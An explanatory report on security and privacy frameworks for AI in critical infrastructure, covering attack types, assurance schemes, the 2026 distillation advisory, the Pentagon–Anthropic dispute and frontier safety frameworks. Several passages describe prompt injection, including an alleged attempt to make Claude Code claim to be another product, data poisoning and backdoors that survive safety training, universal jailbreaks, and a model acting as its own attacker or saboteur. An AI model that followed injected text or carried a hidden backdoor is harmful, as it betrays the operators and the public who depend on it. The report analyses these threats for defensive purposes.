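# Security and privacy frameworks for AI in critical infrastructure and industry

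## AI in critical sectors and what there is to protect

A security framework for AI is a published document in which an organisation states what it protects, against whom, by what measures, and who checks those measures. Companies that train AI models, standards bodies and governments all publish them. The frameworks cover the models, the data that customers send to the models and, increasingly, the outside systems that the models can act on. They once mattered mainly to the companies and their customers, but now they also matter to people who have never used a chatbot, because power grids, hospitals, banks and government agencies have begun to depend on AI.

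### Critical infrastructure and the machines that run it

The usual American definition of critical infrastructure, from a 2001 statute, covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal agencies sort these into 16 sectors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), private companies own much of this infrastructure, so federal plans often depend on what the owners are willing to do and pay for.

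The definition of critical infrastructure is hard to apply. The government's first national database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and by then it included petting zoos and water parks. A separate, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal by the group Americans for Responsible Innovation to add AI itself. The group argues that one attack on AI companies or their data centres could spread through several industries at once. Data centres in turn depend on power, water and telecommunications.

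Operational technology (OT) sets these sectors apart from an ordinary office. *Operational technology* (2016), a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Examples include industrial controllers, building automation and door-access systems. NIST adds that every critical infrastructure contains some OT.

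An error in operational technology (OT) can move a valve or open a breaker. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky contrast the failure of an AI model at a bank, which may send a customer a needless fraud alert, with the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility, which may cut off power or water. As a precedent, they note that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since.

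### Where AI is already at work

An AI system that advises a person is very different from one that acts by itself. The California Independent System Operator, which balances supply and demand on most of the state's grid, provides a clear example of AI used for advice. Every day its staff vet requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. In July 2025, the vendor Open Access Technology International announced that the operator would try out its AI tool, Genie, for this work (Smart Energy International, *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*, 2025). Genie uses large language models of the kind behind ChatGPT (California ISO, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*). It gathers information from across the operator's systems and gives staff recommendations in real time (Latitude Media, *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage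 management pilot*), but staff still vet the requests.

AI is also used closer to physical operations. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports that two American power companies put their gains from AI at $20 million from dispatch optimisation and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. Dispatch means deciding which plants run and how hard. Forecasts only inform that decision, while dispatch software can either propose a schedule for a person to approve or send it straight to the plants. The savings figures do not show which arrangement the companies chose.

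According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, Consolidated Edison in New York said in September 2026 that it uses AI to spot equipment problems early, and the New York Power Authority has used AI on drone data to manage the vegetation around its lines. Both uses are advisory, since a person still has to fix the equipment or cut the tree. AI can also act alone, as in the familiar example of fraud screening at banks, where software scores a card payment as it arrives and can block it or send an alert before any employee looks.

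Regulators are still finding out how far AI has spread through these sectors. On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days. The order covers any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which includes plain demand forecasts as well as chatbots, so the resulting numbers will need careful reading. There is good reason to include predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), written for NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues noted that most industrial applications still used it, although generative AI, which produces text or images, was gaining ground.

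An inventory will also miss some uses. *SoK* (2026), by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, uses the term "shadow AI" for tools that employees use without approval or any record. If an engineer pastes a fault report into a public chatbot, that use will not appear in a filing to the commission, even though the report has left the organization.

### The path of one request

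Suppose a breaker at a substation trips twice in one morning, and an engineer at a transmission company asks an AI assistant what to check. Three organisations are involved. The transmission company is the operator, and the vendor that built the assistant is the deployer. The developer trained the underlying model and usually runs it on servers that the operator never sees.

The engineer logs in and types a question that names the substation and its fault. Both the login and the question are worth stealing. The vendor's application then puts a system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions, before the question and searches the company's manuals, incident tickets, grid-topology notes and suppliers' advisories for relevant passages to add. This use of search is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it lets anyone who can edit one of those documents add text to the model's input.

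The application sends the whole bundle to the developer's servers along with a key, in effect a long password that identifies the vendor as a paying customer. Anyone who steals the key can pose as the vendor. The servers may keep a log of questions and answers, and a log from a grid operator's assistant is close to a list of the grid's weak points. In a hospital, the application would send a patient's symptoms and medical record the same way.

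The model then computes an answer using its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weights were learned from training data, which someone may have tampered with long before the engineer asked anything. The model may also have memorised parts of that data.

If the assistant only answers questions, its output goes no further than the engineer's screen. An agent, a model that takes actions with tools, may instead output a command to look up the breaker's history, open a work order or change a setting. The application runs the command with its own credentials, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished. Each round can bring in new text from outside, and the agent's permissions limit what a bad command can do.

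AI systems use third-party software at every stage. Thapa and colleagues define the AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run the system, including data sources, software libraries, hardware, cloud providers and update channels.

The review also describes a constructed scenario in which an attacker upstream alters a document or a model update, and the assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The operator on duty, short of time and tired of alarms, accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The action puts stress on neighbouring parts of the grid, while other tools reuse the same wrong information and slow the recovery. The evidence for this last step is thin, and the review describes the evidence on spreading failures as sparse. Of its 226 sources, 23 deal with failures that spread from one system to another, compared with 157 on what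 AI adds to attack and defence. The earlier steps need no unusual assumptions, and they are reason enough to doubt that a system is safe merely because it "only advises".

### What attackers want and how they get it

Security engineers describe harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read something, so a leaked log breaks it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the information or diverted the system to other purposes, and a doctored manual violates it. Availability means that the system works when someone needs it, which fails if a flood of junk requests leaves an engineer without an answer. Some of the disagreement about AI security arises because organizations have different priorities. A company that sells access to a model has strong reasons to worry about secrets, while a utility can usually survive a leak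 more easily than a wrong command or a control room outage.

Vassilev and colleagues use much the same three properties and add a fourth attacker aim specific to generative AI. This aim is to make the model do what its owner has forbidden, such as help with something harmful to others. The victim may then be someone with no connection to the developer, vendor or operator.

Poisoning is an attack made before anyone uses a model, by tampering with its training data or with the model itself during training. Developers collect text from all over the web, and a published dataset may be only a list of addresses, so an attacker can buy one of the listed domains and change the page's contents. Tampering with a relatively small share of the data can be enough. One result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen word or phrase triggers it. Researchers have found backdoors that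 survive further safety training, which makes a poisoned model hard to recognise and clean.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a model already in use, without changing the model itself, so that the model misinterprets it. In one well-known case, small changes to an image of a stop sign led a vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign. An intruder could try the same on an AI system that monitors a utility's network for break-ins.

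Prompt injection is the equivalent attack on language models. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them. The attacker may be the user (direct injection) or may plant the text in a web page, an email or a supplier's advisory that someone else's assistant later reads (indirect injection). The attack works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so nothing marks the advisory as data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

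Data extraction means getting a model to reveal its training data or private documents it has been given, sometimes just by asking. Vassilev and colleagues cite tests in which certain models revealed details such as email addresses at rates above 8%, although the models might attach an address to the wrong person. Attackers tend to extract more of a record when they already know part of it.

An attacker who breaks into the servers, or an insider who already works there, can steal a model's weights by copying the files. A slower method, called model extraction, is to send the model many queries and use the answers to work out its parameters or train an imitation. This does not normally produce an exact copy, but an imitation can still be valuable in itself and for rehearsing attacks on the original.

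A supply-chain compromise enters through something the victim trusts, such as a software library, a plug-in or a model downloaded from a third party. This attack particularly worries infrastructure specialists because two utilities with separate grids, staff and control rooms may still rely on the same model, and a single compromise upstream would reach both.

### Commitments, controls and assurance

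Nearly every dispute about AI security frameworks involves commitments, controls and assurance, which are easy to confuse. A commitment is a statement of what an organisation will do. A control is a specific measure that does it. Assurance is evidence that the control exists and works. For example, a developer may commit to preventing any employee acting alone from stealing its model weights. The matching control could be software that requires two people to approve each access. An auditor could provide assurance by trying to get in with only one person's approval and failing.

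A control can be real and still give little assurance. Differential privacy, a method for keeping individual records from leaking out of a trained model or a published statistic, is a good example. It adds random noise to the computation so that no one record can change the result very much. In its original form the guarantee is an inequality. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results of the computation M. Then

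P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε gives strong protection. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing your record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. But strong protection reduces accuracy, and organisations often choose large values. The 2020 US Census release used ε = 19.61, for which the factor e^ε is roughly 330 million, a bound so loose that on its own it rules out almost nothing. The true leakage is probably far smaller, because the bound covers the worst case, but the formula doesn't show how much smaller. Vassilev and colleagues therefore also recommend planting made-up, easily recognised records in the training data and checking whether the model reveals them.

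Operators have the same difficulty. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, Wilden (2026) quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did, and why. This is one person's judgement, but if it is right, those utilities could not show that their controls worked even if they did. New York's order calls for written policies as well as inventories, and the commission plans to compare them with accepted governance frameworks. The comparison will show which utilities have made sensible commitments, but a utility with an excellent policy could still pass without a working control.

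People who agree on all of this still disagree about who should be mainly responsible for security and what should come first. Some would let developers set and enforce their own safeguards, since they know their models best and can change the rules fastest. Others would treat AI as software and extend the security standards that organisations already use, as NIST does in its December 2025 draft Cyber AI Profile. People who worry most about espionage would first protect model weights, with defences strong enough to stop a hostile state. Pendleton and colleagues and the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* stress resilience, so that power and water keep flowing when an AI system fails or an attack succeeds. Some people expect none of this to happen reliably until the law requires it and outsiders can inspect the systems.

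## Why AI developers write security frameworks

AI developers began publishing security frameworks before any law required them to, though some laws now do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and other developers followed with similar documents. People usually offer four explanations for the early frameworks: rivals and hostile states want the models, customers want proof of security before they buy, governments are unusually demanding customers, and a published framework is useful in politics. All four are probably true to some degree, but the differences matter because a company writes each promise with some reader in mind and has the most reason to be exact about what that reader will check.

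### Rivals and states want the models

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models on an "industrial scale". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The alleged method is distillation, a kind of model extraction in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to the scale, which they put at billions of tokens (fragments of words) since at least late 2024, and to how the companies allegedly got around access restrictions.

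According to the advisory, the companies send requests through a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which hide the requests' origin. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If an American company blocks one route, software switches to another. Other software checks for suspicious drops in answer quality. The agencies also allege that MiniMax used prompt injection to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that it was a MiniMax product.

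The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills but give no records that an outsider could check. The DeepSeek list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models the company allegedly drew on between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These oddities don't clear either company, but the lists deserve less trust than their detail suggests.

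China rejected the accusations the next day. The foreign ministry called them unfounded and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). Four of the companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Researchers had already complained of missing evidence in July, when American officials made earlier claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

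Better evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which appeared in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translating them with another OpenAI model and building 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba's researchers described using OpenAI models to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. So the practice is real, but 10,750 examples is far fewer than the millions of exchanges that the agencies allege.

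Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

Guarding the weights doesn't stop distillers, because they query the model as any customer does. The agencies therefore recommend that developers share intelligence and watch for signs such as new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. But honest customers could get worse answers without knowing it if a developer mistook them for distillers. For example, a utility might look much like a distiller if it opened an account and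 ran ten years of maintenance records through it in a weekend.

The threat gives developers a good reason to have security controls but a weaker reason to publish a framework, since a company that fears theft can add controls without publicizing them. The timing doesn't fit well either, because the advisory dates the campaigns to late 2024, a year after the first frameworks. Developers may have feared theft earlier, though, especially of the weights themselves.

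### Customers want proof before they buy

Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant to summarise patient records. Its purchasing staff can't inspect the developer's servers, so they ask for documents that somebody else has checked.

American business customers request a SOC 2 report more often than any other document. In it, an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the accountants' professional body. Every report must cover security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. For example, if the company says it removes departing employees' access within a day, the auditor checks the records for a sample of people who left.

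Such a report provides real assurance, but the company decides which system it covers. A report on the service that customers use may leave out the research computers where staff train the next model. The criteria also do not require anyone to test for prompt injection, so a hospital could read a report that found no problems and still not learn whether the service is vulnerable to it.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certificate confirms that a company has a working routine for finding risks, choosing controls, auditing itself and fixing what it finds. The 2022 edition lists 93 possible controls, and a company may omit any control if it can justify doing so. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI and requires companies to assess how a system could affect people, among other things. Because both certificates cover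 how a company manages its work, a company could hold both and still sell a model that is easy to fool, provided it had identified the weakness and followed its own procedure for accepting the risk.

Federal agencies in the United States rely on the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to vet cloud services. Assessors test each service against a catalogue of NIST controls, and more controls apply when a breach could do more harm. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from a case about Anthropic's government work, records that Claude received authorisation at the High level in June 2025. FedRAMP is much more demanding than a management certificate, but it mostly tests the cloud around the model, including accounts, encryption, logs and patches, so it doesn't establish that the model gives sound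 advice about a patient or a circuit breaker.

Under American health-privacy law, a hospital that sends patient records to a vendor also needs a business associate agreement, in which the vendor promises to limit its use of the records, protect them and report breaches. The agreement makes the vendor liable, but nobody has to test anything before signing it. It may also cover only some of the vendor's products, so it may not apply when a doctor pastes a record into the vendor's consumer chatbot.

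Insurers add their own conditions. Applicants for cyber insurance typically answer questions about backups and about multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Insurers often don't check the answers until there is a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of an American manufacturer, International Control Services, saying that the firm had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. These questionnaires give companies a financial reason to answer truthfully, but insurers can't tell from the answers alone whether they are true.

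The money at stake makes it plausible that developers write security frameworks to satisfy customers. In July 2025, a month after the FedRAMP authorisation, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Agencies had used Claude since 2024, so the authorisation may not have caused the award, but a supplier without one would struggle to compete for the work. Customer demand does not explain everything in the frameworks, though. Cloud companies held SOC 2 reports long before chatbots, and a hospital's purchasing department has little reason to ask whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Much of the text in frontier safety frameworks, which tie stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, concerns questions of that kind.

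### When the buyer is a government

A government can do more to a supplier than stop buying from it. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over whether a developer's influence over its own model is a safeguard or a security risk.

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

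On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label in 2010 to protect military systems from adversaries who might sabotage them through a supplier. To justify the designation on security grounds, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the military would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden backdoors.

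The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On the evidence before the court, Anthropic could not view the military's prompts or change or shut down a deployed model. A new version arrives only as a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

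The federal appeals court in Washington, which reviewed the other designation under a 2018 procurement law, refused to suspend it in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in military systems presented a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the majority left it to the secretary to balance the risks from new technology.

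On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

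The Pentagon's worry has some basis. Anthropic can't alter a deployed model, but it trains the next one, and testing might miss a well-hidden backdoor. The same is true of every developer, though, and the government's own conduct makes its specific fear of Anthropic harder to believe. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. A department that feared sabotage would be unlikely to allow that use.

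The Pentagon has a better argument about who gives the orders. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. No commander would want to make that call during a battle. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that the military needs "full access" to any model in its sensitive systems. But a buyer who objects to a contract's terms can choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move.

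Civilian agencies were also affected. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access to Claude within days, and the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to identify what depended on it and look for alternatives. No technical failure was involved. A supplier's dispute with the government can threaten availability for an operator, just as a cyberattack can.

The case also gives developers a reason to make different promises to different buyers. The public may be reassured that a developer monitors how people use its model, but an intelligence agency would regard that monitoring as a leak. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

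### A framework is useful in politics

Spelda and Stritecky (2025) offer a more sceptical explanation in *Security practices in AI development*. They argue that because nobody can guarantee a model is safe, companies support their safety claims with visible routines, such as testing a model with hostile prompts (red teaming), and with announcements of planned research. The routines make the claims acceptable to the public and regulators, which lets commercial development continue.

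The first half of the argument is technical. A program with 50 independent yes-or-no branches has 2^50 possible paths, about a quadrillion, so testers can try only a small sample and must guess about the rest. Language models accept almost any text as input, so testers can cover an even smaller share of cases. Spelda and Stritecky also cite an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safety training with fewer than 100 further examples. They conclude that current methods are poorly suited to giving guarantees, though good for developing products.

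This argument is convincing about guarantees, but few engineers would promise one for any complex system. The inference about motive is weaker. As evidence of political influence, Spelda and Stritecky cite President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, which gave red teaming a prominent role. Companies had already made voluntary commitments at the White House. But officials may have chosen red teaming because it was the best method available, and Spelda and Stritecky also raise the possibility of a successful public-private partnership. Their argument is about safety training and testing, so it applies only partly to security, where an auditor can check whether a control such as two-person approval for access to model weights works.

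Developers admit to part of the political motive and defend it. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described policies like his company's as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. On this view, it is better for companies to try out rules that lawmakers can later adopt than for lawmakers to guess. Amodei defended the limits on military use similarly, telling the Pentagon that they came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail.

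Anthropic risked a lot of money for its two limits, telling the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. This weakens the objection that a company which drafts the prototype can leave out whatever it would find expensive. Michael's memo accused the company of exploiting the negotiations for public relations, and the dispute did bring it a great deal of attention, but a company that cared only about its image could have found a cheaper way to improve it.

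### Which promises should be precise

If these explanations are right, the wording of the frameworks should reflect them. The table shows what one would expect to find if each motive were the only one.

| Motive | Where promises should be precise | Where they should be vague |
|---|---|---|
| Threat from rivals and states | Who may reach the weights, and which attackers the defences should stop | Details that would help an attacker |
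| Customers' demands | Encryption, staff access, how long the company keeps data, how soon it reports a breach | Whether the model resists manipulation |
| Government as buyer | Permitted uses, and who can read, change or switch off a deployed model | The developer's influence over the next version |
| Politics | Steps the company can show it took, such as testing before release | Which test result would stop a release |

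Customer demand is most convincing as an explanation for the ordinary parts of security, which buyers review with lawyers and checklists. It is a poor explanation for capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Politics explains those better, as does a sincere belief that the models could become dangerous.

However, precise wording does not prove security. Anthropic's ban on two military uses was a very precise commitment, but only a contract backed it. The company had no technical means of enforcing the ban and could not see whether the Pentagon complied.

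A developer may also write vaguely about a dangerous capability because nobody yet knows how to measure it, and a false number would be worse than none. One way to distinguish this from evasion is to compare successive versions of the framework. If ignorance is the cause, the wording should become more exact as measurement improves, whereas a company protecting its freedom to act is more likely to loosen the wording as its models approach the threshold.

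## The case for developers setting their own safeguards

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves how to protect their most capable models. Their best argument is that they know the models best. A developer learns what a new model can do before anyone outside has heard of it, and it already knows where the weights are and which employees can reach them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests, and was already restricting work on the model. A government agency would first have to find out that Astra existed, so it would struggle to move that fast.

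Written rules also go out of date. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. A legislature would be even less likely to keep up. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested frontier models for three years, wants to help developers agree on good practice and is not seeking to mandate requirements, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). But the institute also thinks AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk.

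Developers also argue that safeguards should be stronger for more capable models. Google DeepMind (2025) aims to address risks "in proportion to their severity", and OpenAI and Anthropic take the same approach. Strong safeguards are expensive. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors. Imposing that on a small model that forecasts electricity demand would be wasteful.

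The case for developers setting their own safeguards is mostly about the present, so one can accept it and still want outside rules later. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is in effect a set of if-then rules, and OpenAI's handling of Astra shows the steps.

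The company starts with a threat, a way someone could use the model to cause severe harm. In hacking, for example, an attacker who could not break into a well-defended power company alone might be able to with the model's help.

The company then sets a capability threshold for that threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from 2023 and was revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

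Next, staff test the model, which is the hardest step because a low score may only mean that the testers failed to get the best out of it. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model try a task many times and keeping the best result. A cautious developer therefore asks whether it can rule the ability out, not just whether the ability has appeared in tests. OpenAI couldn't rule it out for Astra, so it began to tighten its controls before it was sure.

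Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development, since someone could steal the model, or it could break into a computer system by itself, before any customer uses it. For Astra, OpenAI said it was adding isolated test environments, limits on network access, encryption and other protection for the weights, and monitors that read the model's reasoning and can interrupt it.

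At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

The last step is to publish a report. OpenAI published its finding about Astra within a day. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that describes its models' dangerous abilities, its safeguards and why it thinks the remaining risk is worth taking.

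### What each framework protects, and from whom

The three companies fill in these steps differently, and security is where the differences matter most to anyone who relies on the models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Model weights, internal tools, the training process | Model weights, and outside systems that a model in training might reach | Mainly model weights |
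| Attackers included | Criminals, activist hackers, corporate spies, ordinary employees, states that attack indiscriminately | Thieves, people who misuse the model, and the model itself | More capable attackers as the model becomes more capable |
| Attackers excluded for now | States that target the company, sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state | None listed | Highly capable states, at the lower capability levels |
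| Named controls | A colleague's approval for access to weights, approved software only, decoys | Isolated environments, no live internet in training, monitoring, a halt system | Mostly a security level, with the details left open |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and a trust | Leadership, with advice from senior staff and oversight by a board committee | Councils inside the company |
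| If safeguards are not ready | A promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors | No release of a High model, and no development of a Critical one without safeguards | No general release until a council accepts the safety argument |

Anthropic is the most specific about attackers. An earlier edition of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), lists the attackers that its present protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), should stop. The list includes states that try the same attack on many companies but excludes states that single out Anthropic.

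The company described the controls in October 2024, when many were in place and the rest were planned. To get temporary access to the weights, an employee must use a hardware key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval. Computers run only approved software. Security staff also leave decoys on the network, including fake weights, which no honest employee has reason to open.

OpenAI doesn't rank attackers in this way, but its directors are under an unusual legal constraint. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), which monitors OpenAI's restructuring into a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for allowing it. One of them requires the directors to consider only the company's mission, and therefore not its profits, when they make safety and security decisions. It would be difficult to prove that a director had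 considered profits, but Anthropic's policy contains no comparable duty.

Google links each of its "critical capability levels" to a level on a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND. The newest version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. An independent review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes two changes: a stricter standard called Security Level 2+, and "tracked" capability levels that supplement the critical ones. It also finds the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement. Google DeepMind requires an internal review of the safety argument before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. In September 2025 it extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that can advance AI research.

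These documents are voluntary. A separate paper, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the duties that California and the European Union impose, and Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in other documents.

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft all use capability thresholds, but they respond differently when a model reaches one. Meta's February 2025 policy counted a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model that only matched what other tools could do would not qualify. It also limited protection against theft to what was commercially practicable. An earlier edition of METR's comparison notes that xAI relies much more on numerical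 scores in fixed tests. Outsiders can check a score more easily, but a developer can train a model to do well on a known test.

Amazon and Microsoft also run cloud services that host other companies' models, so they can rely on security they already sell to customers. Microsoft promised in its 2025 policy to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, which is a simpler promise than Anthropic now makes.

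### How Anthropic's promises have changed

Companies can revise their frameworks quickly, but this is an advantage only if the revisions are good. Anthropic keeps a public record of its changes, which makes it the easiest company to check and criticise.

Some of the early revisions were minor. The company had promised to test its models every three months, finished one round three days late, and in October 2024 changed the interval to six months, arguing that hurried tests were worse. It also dropped a promise to protect its less capable models against distillation, reasoning that they could not yet do anything very dangerous. This makes sense for a policy about catastrophes, but it left out the kind of theft that American agencies complained about most strongly in 2026.

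The revision of 14 May 2025 was more contentious. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

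In explaining the change, Anthropic said the main danger at this level was that large numbers of people without specialist training would get help with biological or chemical weapons. They would need the model without its safeguards, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to get it through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft of the model's weights. It also said that few employees could steal the weights, and that theft hardly mattered for the other danger at this level, sabotage by AI systems inside the company.

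The argument about jailbreaks is weaker than it looks, because a company can block a jailbreak once it discovers it, but a thief who posts the weights online permanently gives everyone a copy without safeguards. Few employees could carry out the theft, but a two-person rule is meant to stop those few. Anthropic may still have been right that the risk was small. But if its reasoning was sound in May, it was also sound in March 2025, when the company published the previous edition of the policy with the stricter wording.

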